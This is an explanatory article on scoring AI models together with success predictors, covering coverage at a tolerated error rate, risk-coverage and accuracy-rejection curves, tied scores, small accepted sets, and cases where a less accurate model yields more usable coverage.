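# Scoring an AI model jointly with its success predictor

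## What it means to score a model together with its success predictor

A success predictor estimates how likely an AI model is to get a given task right. It can be anything that produces such an estimate, from a small statistical model to a person who has used the system for months. Joint metrics rate the AI model and its predictor as one unit. The predictor selects which tasks go to the model, and the score is how much work the model can be given before its error rate exceeds a limit the user has set. Ordinary benchmark accuracy measures only how often the model is right.

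Scoring a model together with its success predictor matters when two models fail in different ways. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) describes two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other has a better overall record, but its failures are random. The owner of the first system can let the car drive in daylight and take the wheel at dusk. For the second system, any selection of trips will fail about as often as all the trips together, so its owner must either accept that rate or watch the road the whole time. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge the first system safer, which is right as long as the second one's failure rate is too high to accept. If that rate is already low enough, the owner doesn't need to select trips, and the more accurate system is the better choice.

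Models with the same average performance can differ greatly in how predictable they are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues, 2023) describes six imaginary self-driving cars that all score 62.5% on average. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a formula with one variable predicts either car well. Two more cars need both variables. The last two show no simple pattern, and possibly none at all. A predictor that measures only the bends in the road would also predict the fog-sensitive car poorly. Predictability therefore depends on the predictor as well as the model, which is the main reason to score them as a pair instead of grading each model's predictability separately.

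### The terms

An instance is one task item, such as a prompt, an exam question, or a trip. The model either succeeds or fails on it. The predictor gives each instance a score, which is higher when success looks more likely, and the user picks a threshold. Instances that score above the threshold form the predicted-safe region and go to the model. The user rejects the rest, which usually means sending them to a person or a more expensive system. A pair is one model with one predictor.

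Two numbers describe what a pair does at a given threshold:

- coverage = accepted instances ÷ all instances
- selective error = the model's failures on accepted instances ÷ accepted instances

Suppose 600 of 1,000 instances score above the threshold and the model fails on 30 of those 600. Coverage is 60% and selective error is 5%. The 400 rejected instances do not count toward selective error. If the threshold is low enough that every instance passes, coverage is 100% and selective error equals the model's ordinary error rate. Raising the threshold can only reduce coverage. Whether it also reduces selective error depends on the predictor, and it won't if the predictor is useless.

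These definitions follow *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), which writes the pair as (f, g). The function f makes the prediction, and g decides whether to release it. In that paper, coverage is the average of g over the whole distribution of inputs, and risk is the average loss on the inputs that g accepts. Test-set figures are estimates of these quantities because nobody observes the whole distribution. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) adds the threshold, so that g accepts an input when a confidence score exceeds a cut-off. It also notes that the score may come from a separate model that has no influence on f's predictions.

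Papers use different names for these concepts. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the success predictor an assessor. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls it a rejector and uses "predictor" for the model itself. Selective error is often called selective risk.

### Why accuracy and predictor quality both fall short

The example of the six cars shows the problem with scoring by accuracy alone. The obvious fix is to score the predictor too, and there are three common ways to do that.

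AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predictor score than a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four success-failure pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. If the predictor gives 50 instances a score of 0.8, the model should succeed on about 40 of them.

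The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the model succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score.

Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, or vice versa. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) note in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* that a constant score equal to the model's accuracy can be perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding what to reject. Conversely, halving every score from a good predictor keeps the instances in the same order, so AUROC does not change, but the probabilities are now wrong.

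Galil and colleagues compare two models that forecast stock movements. The first is right 95% of the time and gives every forecast a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor using the second model can avoid every loss by ignoring forecasts marked 0.4. With the first model, each trade has a 5% risk of loss, and the confidence scores don't show which trades are bad. Yet the first model has the better Brier score (0.0475 against 0.16) and perfect calibration, while the second model's confidence is off by 0.4 on every forecast. The second model has the better AUROC (1 against 0.5). Which model is preferable still depends on the investor, since the first offers many more trades.

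Neither AUROC nor any other metric that grades only the predictor is enough to score the pair. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that if a benchmark ranked pairs by predictor quality, the winner would be a model that always fails, because its predictor can output zero every time and earn a perfect Brier score and perfect calibration. AUROC is undefined for this model, since there are no successes to compare with the failures. But if a model succeeds on one instance in a thousand and its predictor ranks that instance first, AUROC is 1, even though the user can hand over only a thousandth of the work. A joint metric gives the always-failing model a coverage of zero at any useful error rate, since any answer the user accepts will be wrong.

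The Brier score has a further problem when the models differ, because a more accurate model can improve the score even if the predictor is no better. A predictor that always gives the model's average success rate, whatever the instance, scores 0.25 if the model is right half the time and 0.0475 (lower is better) if it is right 95% of the time.

### Where the predictor gets its information

A predictor can use the input alone, before the model has run. It can instead use the model's activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes as it processes the input. A predictor can also use the model's output, either the answer or a confidence figure the model generates when asked.

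Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared all three on six open language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The input-only predictor was a classifier trained on a numerical summary of the question's text. For the activations they used a very simple probe. They averaged the activations over questions the model answered correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction; a new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. For stated confidence they prompted the model for a percentage. They trained the first two predictors on general trivia questions and then tested all three on other material as well. The AUROC figures for one of the models, Mistral 7B Instruct, are fairly typical:

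| Information used | Trivia (as in training) | Birth years of notable people | Countries of cities | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question text | 0.846 | 0.673 | 0.710 | 0.559 |
| Activations | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.579 |
| Stated confidence | 0.570 | 0.625 | 0.705 | 0.525 |

On familiar questions, the text-only predictor did best for five of the six models. On the birth-year and city questions, the activation probe did best for all six, which suggests that the text-only predictor had partly learned quirks of the trivia set. Every method did poorly on the maths problems, with none exceeding 0.601 for any model. Stated confidence did badly nearly everywhere, but for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, it reached 0.913 on simple arithmetic and beat the probe. These models are small by current standards, and stated confidence may well improve in larger ones.

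An input-only predictor works with any model, including one whose internals are closed to the user, and the model doesn't have to run on the instances the predictor rejects. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) reports that earlier work with small predictors of this kind found it possible to reject almost half of the failures before running much larger language models. Before such a predictor can be used, however, someone has to run the model on many instances and record where it fails. The paper also cites a test in which human forecasters predicted GPT-4's successes only marginally better than guessing.

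Reading activations requires access to the model's internals and one pass over the input, but no generated text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and 2,560 examples worked as well as the full set of 48,540. Probes are less accurate when the model reasons at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) probed the open model GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems before it generated anything. Raising the model's reasoning setting from low to high increased its success rate from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64, plausibly because more of the work then happens after the probe reads the activations. A more flexible, non-linear probe recovered most of the loss (0.76), so part of the signal was still there in a form the simple probe could not use. A predictor based on word frequencies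 in the question also got worse, falling from 0.68 to 0.58.

A predictor that uses the model's output needs the most compute, because the model has to run first. After that, reading the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer takes no extra compute, while sampling several answers and checking whether they agree multiplies the compute needed. A predictor can also combine sources. Eusebi and colleagues added features of the model's activations to its answer probability, and this ranked errors better than the probability alone in 41 of 45 model-dataset pairs.

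A benchmark therefore has to specify what information a predictor may use. Otherwise someone can enter a stronger model as the predictor, have it solve each problem itself, and reject every answer that disagrees with its own. Such a pair might score very well, but because the predictor would be checking answers, the score would reveal little about whether anyone could have foreseen the first model's failures. PredictaBoard bars predictors from using the model's outputs but allows them to use its activations. It gives three reasons for this rule: it removes any hidden reliance on knowing the right answer, it prevents a persuasive model from swaying the predictor, and it saves computation on instances where failure is foreseeable. However, the rule excludes information that a real user might have and want, and someone who will run the model on every instance anyway has no reason to follow it.

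### From the reject option to benchmarks of pairs

The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied how machines that read printed characters could make the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. *Learning with Rejection*, by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, credits Chow with the first study of this trade-off and gives the best rule for when all the probabilities are known. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the rule is to reject whenever the chance of error is at least c. In practice nobody knows those probabilities, so most later work is about estimating them or doing without them.

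Character recognition also produced something close to a benchmark for pairs of a model and its success predictor. In a test run by NIST, the US standards agency, entrants could submit a confidence figure for each character image along with their system's reading. NIST used these figures to set the order in which to reject images, and plotted each system's error rate against its rejection rate.

El-Yaniv and Wiener named the field selective classification in 2010 and introduced the definitions of coverage and risk above. They wrote that most earlier work had added a reject mechanism to a particular learning method. Cortes and colleagues later trained the classifier and the rejection rule together as two separate functions. They argued that a cut-off on the classifier's own score can be too restrictive, and gave a simple one-dimensional case in which no such cut-off picks out the right region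 to reject.

*Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) moved the predictor outside the model. It proposed that every deployed AI system come with an assessor, an estimator trained on the system's test results. A year later, Zhou and colleagues asked which pairing of a system with a predictor of its validity gives the best trade-off between performance and predictability. PredictaBoard turned that question into a benchmark in 2025. Each entry pairs a model with a predictor, and researchers can submit a new model, a new predictor or both.

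## Scoring one pair by its coverage at a tolerated error rate

Coverage at a tolerated error rate, ε, is the largest share of instances a user can give to the model while keeping its error rate on them at or below ε. To compute it, an evaluator needs to know the predictor's score for each test instance and whether the model succeeded on it.

### The procedure

1. Collect test instances that played no part in training the model or the predictor. Record the predictor's score for each one, then run the model on all of them and mark each result as a success or a failure. The model has to run even on low-scoring instances, because a low enough threshold would accept them.
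2. Sort the instances by score, highest first.
3. For every k from 1 to n, where n is the number of instances, count the model's failures among the top k. Coverage is k ÷ n, and selective error is the number of failures ÷ k.
4. Plot the results for every k.
5. Find the largest k whose selective error is no more than ε. The pair's score is k ÷ n, or zero if no k qualifies.

Here is the calculation for ten instances, three of which the model gets wrong:

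| k | Predictor score | Outcome | Coverage | Accuracy on top k | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | success | 10% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.92 | success | 20% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.88 | success | 30% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.85 | failure | 40% | 0.75 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.80 | success | 50% | 0.80 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.75 | success | 60% | 0.83 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.70 | success | 70% | 0.86 | 14.3% |
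| 8 | 0.60 | failure | 80% | 0.75 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.45 | success | 90% | 0.78 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.30 | failure | 100% | 0.70 | 30% |

At ε = 20%, the largest k that qualifies is 7, so coverage is 70%. At ε = 10%, it is 3, so coverage is 30%. Coverage stays at 30% until ε reaches 14.3%, where it jumps to 70%, and then stays there until ε reaches 22.2%, where it jumps to 90%. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that coverage on N instances moves in steps of 1/N if no two scores are tied, so a larger test set allows finer steps.

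Two common plots of these results are the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows accuracy against the share of instances rejected, and the risk-coverage curve, which shows selective error against coverage. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2010) uses the first to compare classifiers of gene-expression data. Both plots contain the same information, because the rejection rate is one minus coverage and accuracy is one minus selective error, so rotating either plot by half a turn produces the other. For example, the row for k = 7 is the point (0.70, 0.143) on the risk-coverage curve and (0.30, 0.857) on the accuracy-rejection curve.

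The accuracy-rejection curve starts where the user rejects nothing, at the model's ordinary accuracy, here 0.70. It ends where the user rejects everything and accuracy is zero divided by zero, which Nadeem and colleagues set to 100% by convention. Every pair shares that endpoint, so it adds nothing to a pair's coverage.

### Fixing the threshold or fixing the error rate

Suppose the user accepts every instance that scores 0.80 or more. Five of the ten instances qualify, and the model succeeds on four of them, so accuracy in the predicted-safe region is 80%. This figure is useful to someone who already runs a system with a set threshold and wants to know how often accepted results are wrong.

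The result can depend on whether a score exactly at the threshold is accepted. Galil and colleagues accept only scores above the threshold, while Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, also accept scores equal to it. Under Galil and colleagues' rule, a threshold of 0.80 accepts four instances, and accuracy is 75%.

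Fixing ε suits a user who knows what error rate they can tolerate and wants to know how much work the pair can take over. At ε = 20%, the pair can handle 70% of the instances if the user accepts scores of 0.70 or more. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 raises coverage from 50% to 70% and reduces selective error from 20% to 14.3%. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, point out that only the lower envelope of the risk-coverage curve is worth using, meaning the points that no other point beats on both coverage and error. In the example those are k = 3, 7, 9 and 10, so the pair's score can take only four values.

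Accuracy in the predicted-safe region means little without the region's size. Accepting scores of 0.90 or more gives 100% accuracy but covers only two of the ten instances. An evaluator who picks the threshold and reports only accuracy could make many mediocre pairs look perfect. Thresholds also don't carry over between predictors, because predictors can use different scales. Coverage at ε avoids this problem because, like AUROC, it uses only the order of the scores.

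A model's usable coverage can be much lower than its accuracy. Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos with sound in *Knowing When to Answer*. One model, QA-TIGER, was right more than 77% of the time. With the probability it gave its chosen answer as the predictor score, it could answer only about 14% of the questions at an error rate of 1%. The best image classifier for this purpose in Galil and colleagues' study reached 47% coverage at ε = 1% and 80% at ε = 5%.

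Reporting coverage at several values of ε is helpful because predictors with similar coverage at a loose limit can differ greatly at a strict one. Dancette and colleagues trained two predictors for CLIP-ViL, a model that answers questions about images. The first learned from the model's results on its own training questions. A model can fit those questions too well, and a predictor trained on the results may then learn to accept almost everything. The second learned from the results of several copies of the model, each trained on part of the data and tested on the rest. CLIP-ViL's accuracy was 70.7% in both cases. At ε = 10%, replacing the first predictor with the second raised coverage only from 56.1% to 57.4%, but at ε = 1% it raised coverage from 6.5% to 18.4%.

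A user may instead have a fixed capacity for handling rejected work. If a human reviewer can take three instances in ten, the model must take at least seven, and the user wants the lowest selective error possible under that constraint. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) treats minimizing error under a floor on coverage as the mirror image of maximizing coverage under a limit on error. The floor should be a minimum rather than an exact target, because covering more instances can lower the selective error. In the example, a user who must cover at least half the instances gets the lowest selective error by covering 70%.

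Coverage at ε does not give the actual error rate, which is 14.3% in the example when ε is 20%, so the evaluator should report that as well. Because ε limits the average error over all accepted instances, the last ones accepted can be much riskier than ε suggests. Going from 30% to 70% coverage in the example adds four instances, and the model fails on one of them, an error rate of 25% that the three earlier successes offset. The measure is meant to allow this. Franc and colleagues prove that even when all the probabilities are known, the rule that maximises coverage may accept instances whose own expected error is above the limit. A user who needs every accepted instance to be safe needs a different rule.

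### When a stricter threshold gives more errors

Raising the threshold can increase selective error. Accepting the top four instances gives an error of 25%, against 14.3% for the top seven. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, explain why with a sum that amounts to a running balance. At ε = 20%, each accepted success adds 0.2 to the balance and each accepted failure subtracts 0.8. The pair is within the limit whenever the balance is zero or more. After three successes the balance is 0.6. The failure at k = 4 takes it to −0.2, three more successes bring it up to 0.4, and the failure at k = 8 takes it to −0.4. It stays negative after that. One failure cancels four successes at ε = 20%, nine at 10% and 99 at 1%.

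Because the balance can recover, an evaluator can read off the score in two ways. Starting from the top and stopping at the first violation gives 30% coverage at ε = 20%, while taking the largest valid coverage gives 70%. Tran and colleagues, Galil and colleagues, and *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) all use the largest coverage that stays within the error budget. Dancette and colleagues write of the "largest consecutive subset" of questions. This probably means only that the accepted set may not skip a question in the ranking, but a programmer could read it as an instruction to stop at the first violation.

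Lin and Dong instead require every stricter threshold to pass as well, to exclude isolated thresholds that pass because of random fluctuations in the data. This lowers coverage. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) illustrates this with 10,000 simulated cases whose error curve has a bump in the middle. Forcing the curve to be monotone spreads the bump to neighbouring thresholds and leads to a more cautious choice than the original curve requires.

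The largest valid coverage is the better rule for describing how a pair did on a test set. The user asked for an average error of at most 20%, and the top seven instances meet that. Stopping at the first violation also puts too much weight on the top of the ranking, since a single failure in first place would make the score zero however well the pair did afterwards. That stricter rule is easier to justify when someone has to choose a threshold for new data. Brom and Weigang note that an evaluator can run both rules on the same sample and see whether the results match. When they differ, as here, both figures are worth reporting.

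The two rules differ most when the predictor ranks instances backwards. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, used data on 20 language models that were asked to keep or withdraw each of their answers and to decide whether to bet on it. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of the 524 items. It kept 18.1% of its answers, and only 25.3% of those were right, compared with 98.6% of the answers it withdrew. At ε = 20%, the largest valid coverage for this pair is 100%, because the error rate on all the items is only 14.7%. Stopping at the first violation would give a coverage below 18.1%, since the answers it kept already break the limit. The 100% correctly measures how much work the user can hand over, but the predictor contributed nothing to it.

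### Tied scores

The procedure above assumes that every instance has a different score. No threshold can separate instances with equal scores, so the evaluator should compute selective error only for sets that include all or none of each tied group. Suppose the predictor in the example could only label instances "high" (the first four), "medium" (the next four) or "low" (the last two). The user could then accept 4, 8 or 10 instances, with error rates of 25%, 25% and 30%. Coverage at ε = 20% would therefore drop from 70% to zero.

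Software that doesn't account for ties can hide this drop. If it leaves tied instances in file order when sorting, it will still report 70% for a test file in the original order, even though no threshold can achieve that. It will report zero if the file lists the failures first within each group.

Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers produce many ties. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the open model Qwen3-32B to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences and give its confidence. The model used only eight different values across the dataset and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the sentences and left an error rate of 2.1% on the rest, while the next rejected 39.7% and left 1.3%. Coverage at ε =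 2% was therefore 60.3%, although accepting 76.4% would have exceeded the limit by only a tenth of a percentage point.

A straight line between those two points would show coverage levels that the user cannot choose. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend a stepped curve instead, and found that the choice of curve also changes how methods rank by the area under it.

They reduce the ties by using the probabilities the model assigns to each digit. When the model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position, and averaging over them gives a finer score. The number of distinct values rose from eight to at least 630, and coverage at ε = 2% rose from 60.3% to 71.9%. This method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

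Another remedy is to accept a random part of the tied group at the threshold, as Franc and colleagues' optimal rule does. In the film-review case, the reported percentages imply that the tied group held about 140 sentences with seven errors. Accepting roughly five-sixths of them at random would give about 74% coverage with an expected error of 2%. The user would then reject some sentences that look exactly as safe as others they accept, which may be hard to justify if the instances are patients or loan applicants. Random acceptance does not help in the three-label example, because the "high" group already has an error rate of 25% and a random part of it has the same expected error.

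Cacioli's accuracy figures at fixed coverage levels need the same caution. The two questions give only four levels of confidence, so at most four coverage levels correspond to a real threshold. For DeepSeek-R1, Cacioli reports that accuracy falls to 55.1% at 30% coverage and 11.3% at 10%. The fall itself is not in doubt, but the exact figures can depend on how the sort ordered tied items.

### Very small accepted sets

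The 30% coverage at ε = 10% rests on three instances. Had the model failed on the third, coverage would have been 20%.

When the test set has fewer than 1/ε instances, a single accepted failure pushes the error rate above ε. The score is then the number of consecutive successes at the top of the ranking, divided by n. At ε = 1%, the test set needs at least 100 instances to allow one accepted failure, and far more for the score to be stable.

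One safeguard is a minimum size for the accepted set. Brom and Weigang require at least 20 accepted instances when they choose a threshold from observed accuracy alone. The evaluator has to state the minimum because it changes the score. With a minimum of 20, a pair whose largest valid set has 15 instances gets zero.

Twenty accepted instances are still few. Brom and Weigang also study a Bayesian rule that starts with every accuracy equally likely. Under this rule, an accepted set with no failures needs 58 instances to support an accuracy of 95% with 95% credibility. At the same credibility, three successes out of three support an accuracy of only about 47%.

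### Graded success

Some tasks give partial credit. In the questions about images that Dancette and colleagues used, an answer earns part of the credit if only a few human annotators gave it. The procedure still works if the evaluator replaces the count of failures with the sum of lost credit, so an answer with 0.7 credit adds 0.3. The selective error is then the average credit lost per accepted instance.

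Partial credit can change the score considerably. If the fourth instance in the ten-instance example earned half credit, coverage would rise from 70% to 90% at ε = 20%, and from 30% to 70% at ε = 10%. Partial credit also changes the meaning of ε, because an average loss of 20% could come from one completely wrong answer in five or from five answers that are each slightly wrong. If only complete failures matter, it is better to set a pass mark and score each instance as a success or a failure.

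The definition of success can also affect which predictor looks best. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) studied software that identifies molecules from mass spectra by ranking candidates. They tried two kinds of definition: whether the true molecule was among the top 1, 5 or 20 candidates, and how similar the predicted structure was to the true one. Scores based on uncertainty about the candidates worked best for the top-candidate definitions, while scores based on uncertainty about the predicted structure worked best for similarity. An evaluator should therefore fix the definition of success before comparing pairs. Lin and Dong's method likewise requires the rule for correctness to stay the same from calibration to evaluation.

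### The names in use

Several names refer to the same quantity:

| Name | Source | Label when ε = 20% | Value in the ten-instance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictably valid region (PVR) | PredictaBoard | 0.8 PVR | 70% |
| Coverage at risk (C@R) | Dancette and colleagues, Tran and colleagues | C@20% | 70% |
| Coverage for a selective accuracy constraint (SAC) | Galil and colleagues | SAC of 80% | 70% |
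| Bounded-improvement model | Franc and colleagues | target risk of 0.2 | 70% |

The number in a PVR or SAC label is the minimum accuracy, so a higher number is stricter, while the number in a C@R label is the maximum error, so a lower number is stricter. A 0.95 PVR is therefore the same as C@5%. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) already used the C@R notation for questions about images, giving coverage at 1% and 10% risk as examples. Some papers report the rejection rate at a given error tolerance, which is one minus the coverage, or 30% in the example.

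"Coverage" has another meaning in conformal prediction, a family of methods that can return a set of candidate answers instead of just one. There it usually means how often the set contains the right answer. A conformal method with 90% coverage may therefore return a set for every instance and reject nothing.

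## When the less accurate model gives more usable coverage

Ranking pairs of a model and its success predictor by coverage at a tolerated error rate ε can give a different order from ranking the models by accuracy. In a reversal, the pair with the less accurate model has larger coverage at the same ε.

Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of instances, but its predictor's scores are unrelated to which instances A gets right. Model B succeeds on only 70%, but its predictor is perfect, so every success scores higher than every failure.

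| Tolerated error rate (ε) | Coverage of A | Coverage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 73.7% |
| 10% | 100% | 77.8% |

At ε = 5%, A covers nothing because it fails on about 10% of any selection of instances. On a real test set, its coverage would usually be slightly above zero, since a few successes can rank at the top by luck. B is the better choice for a user who can tolerate 5% errors, and A is better for one who can tolerate 10%.

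### Three conditions for a reversal

A model of accuracy a has an error rate of 1 − a when it handles every instance. If the tolerance ε is at least 1 − a, the model can cover every instance, even with a useless predictor, and no other model can cover more. A less accurate model can therefore cover more only when ε is below the more accurate model's error rate. For B to cover more than A, ε must be below 10%.

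In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect the people whose data is used and usually lowers accuracy. They then measured what share of the images each private model could classify while matching the accuracy an ordinary model reached on all of them. With the probability of the chosen label as the predictor score, the private models covered 83% of a set of clothing images at the loosest privacy setting and 65% at the strictest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they covered 29% and 0% respectively.

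The less accurate model also has a coverage ceiling. Suppose B attempts 1,000 instances and gets 700 right. A perfect predictor puts those 700 first. At ε = 5%, the accepted set may contain one failure for every 19 successes, so the user can add 36 failures and accept 736 instances in all. For a model of accuracy a, the general formula is:

coverage ceiling = min(1, a ÷ (1 − ε))

For B at ε = 5%, the ceiling is 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 73.7%. The formula rearranges a known bound that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses as its standard of comparison. That bound gives the best possible accuracy at each coverage c, which is 100% until c reaches a, and a ÷ c after that. Setting a ÷ c equal to 1 − ε and solving for c gives the ceiling, a ÷ (1 − ε).

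If A covers more than B could with a perfect predictor (B's ceiling), no predictor can make B the better choice at that ε. When both ceilings are below 100%, they are proportional to accuracy, so B's is 70/90, or 78%, of A's. B can then cover more than A only if A covers less than 78% of its own ceiling. For two models with accuracies of 74% and 73%, the figure is 99%, so even a small weakness in the more accurate model's predictor could let the less accurate model cover more.

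The last condition applies to real predictors, which accept some failures and reject some successes. At a given threshold, let s be the share of the model's successes that the user accepts and t the share of its failures. The accepted successes make up as of all instances and the accepted failures (1 − a)t, so:

selective error = (1 − a)t ÷ (as + (1 − a)t)

This is at most ε exactly when:

s ÷ t ≥ (1 − a)(1 − ε) ÷ (aε)

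The left side measures how selective the predictor is at that threshold. An uninformative predictor accepts successes and failures at the same rate, so its left side is 1. For a perfect predictor, the left side has no upper limit, because t is zero until the user has accepted every success. The right side depends only on the model's accuracy and the user's tolerance. A pair has usable coverage only if it meets the inequality at some threshold, and its coverage at that threshold is a·s + (1 − a)·t.

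### Why the more accurate model usually wins

At ε = 5%, where one accepted failure needs 19 accepted successes, A starts with one failure for every nine successes. Its predictor must accept successes at 19/9, or 2.1, times the rate at which it accepts failures. B starts with three failures for every seven successes and needs a ratio of 8.1. The required ratio rises steeply as accuracy falls or the tolerance tightens:

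| Model's accuracy | ε = 10% | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | none | 5.2 |
| 90% | none | 2.1 | 11 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 8.1 | 42 |
| 50% | 9 | 19 | 99 |

"None" means the model already covers everything. B's requirement is always 3.9 times A's because changing ε multiplies both by the same factor.

Suppose B now has a good but imperfect predictor that, at some threshold, accepts 80% of successes and only 10% of failures. B would cover 59% of instances with an error rate of 5.1%. The ratio of the two acceptance rates is 8, just below the 8.1 that B needs, so the user has to try a stricter threshold. With the same acceptance rates, A would cover 73% of instances with an error rate of 1.4%.

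To compare the models over a range of predictors, suppose the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, with the successes centred higher. The distance between the centres then fixes both AUROC and coverage. At ε = 5%, the results are:

| Predictor's AUROC | Coverage of A (90% accurate) | Coverage of B (70% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 0% |
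| 0.7 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 49% |
| 0.95 | 94% | 63% |
| 1 | 95% | 74% |

If A's predictor has an AUROC of 0.8, A covers more than B can with a perfect predictor. If A's predictor has an AUROC of 0.7, B's predictor needs slightly more than 0.9 for B to cover more than A. Few real predictors are that good. Those that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested on Mistral 7B Instruct had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.880.

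A stricter tolerance favours the model with the better predictor. Suppose A's predictor has an AUROC of 0.7 and B's has 0.9. At ε = 10%, A covers everything and B covers 66%. At 5% their coverage is almost equal, and at 2% B covers 28% and A only 6%. B covers more at strict tolerances because its predictor is better at the very top of the ranking, although neither model covers much at that point.

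Improving a weak model's predictor may also add little usable coverage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, on science exam questions. The first predictor was the average log-probability of the answer's words. Replacing it with the model's own check of its answer reduced the error rate at 50% coverage from 46.2% to 32.1%, but raised coverage at ε = 10% only from 0.2% to 9.6%.

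No predictor can eliminate all of the shortfall from the ceiling. Rabanser and Papernot list several causes, including a confidence score that ranks instances wrongly and outcomes that are partly random given the input. If two instances look identical and the model gets one right and the other wrong, no predictor that sees only the input can separate them. B's predictor can therefore be perfect only if its score ranks instances correctly and B's failures are predictable from the input.

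Lower accuracy and weaker prediction can also have a common cause. In the differential privacy experiments, stronger privacy made the models less accurate and moved their curves further below the ceiling. On CIFAR-10, the area between the ceiling and the actual curve grew from 0.019 without privacy to 0.205 at the strictest setting. Galil and colleagues argue that this area is sensitive to accuracy, so some of the increase may reflect lower accuracy rather than weaker prediction. But Rabanser and colleagues also built a simple example in which all the private models misclassified the same outlying point, and those with stronger privacy were more confident in the wrong answer. A reversal requires the less accurate model to fail more predictably.

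### Crossing curves in older classifiers

Nadeem and colleagues tested what was then a common assumption, that the best classifier without a reject option is also the best with one. They trained five standard kinds of classifier, including support vector machines and random forests, mostly on simulated gene-expression data. Each simulated experiment used up to 200 training samples and 10,000 test samples, and they averaged the curves over 100 runs. They sorted the relationships between accuracy-rejection curves into three types:

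- Crossing curves, where one classifier is ahead at low rejection rates and the other at high ones.
- Diverging curves, which start almost together and separate as the user rejects more.
- Evenly spaced curves, where the gap stays about the same.

The less accurate model can overtake the more accurate one only if their curves cross. If the curves diverge, the two models are about equally accurate to begin with, and the predictor determines which is better. In one simulation, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate and a random forest about 85%, but when each model rejected 50% of cases, the random forest was more accurate on the rest.

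A user with a fixed error limit reads such a plot horizontally, choosing the curve that reaches the required accuracy with the fewest rejections. A user with a fixed rejection rate reads it vertically, choosing the highest curve at that rate. If two rising curves cross once, the less accurate model needs fewer rejections to meet any accuracy requirement that lies above the crossing point and that its curve reaches.

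Nadeem and colleagues found crossing curves in 43 of 90 experiments, diverging curves in 64 and evenly spaced curves in 22. The counts total more than 90 because one experiment could show several types. Each experiment compared five classifiers, which make ten pairs, and a single crossing was enough for it to count, so 43 of 90 is not the share of pairs that cross. On real patient data, they named five crossing pairs for colon cancer (62 people) and none for breast cancer (295 people). Curves from small samples are uneven, so some of the colon cancer crossings may be due to chance.

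Galil and colleagues found a larger reversal in a 2023 study of 523 existing image classifiers from two public collections. They tested the models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and used the probability each model gave its chosen label as the predictor score. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but its selective accuracy could not exceed 95% at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at all coverages below 50%. A user with a 5% error limit could therefore use the less accurate model on about half of the images, but could not use the more accurate one at all.

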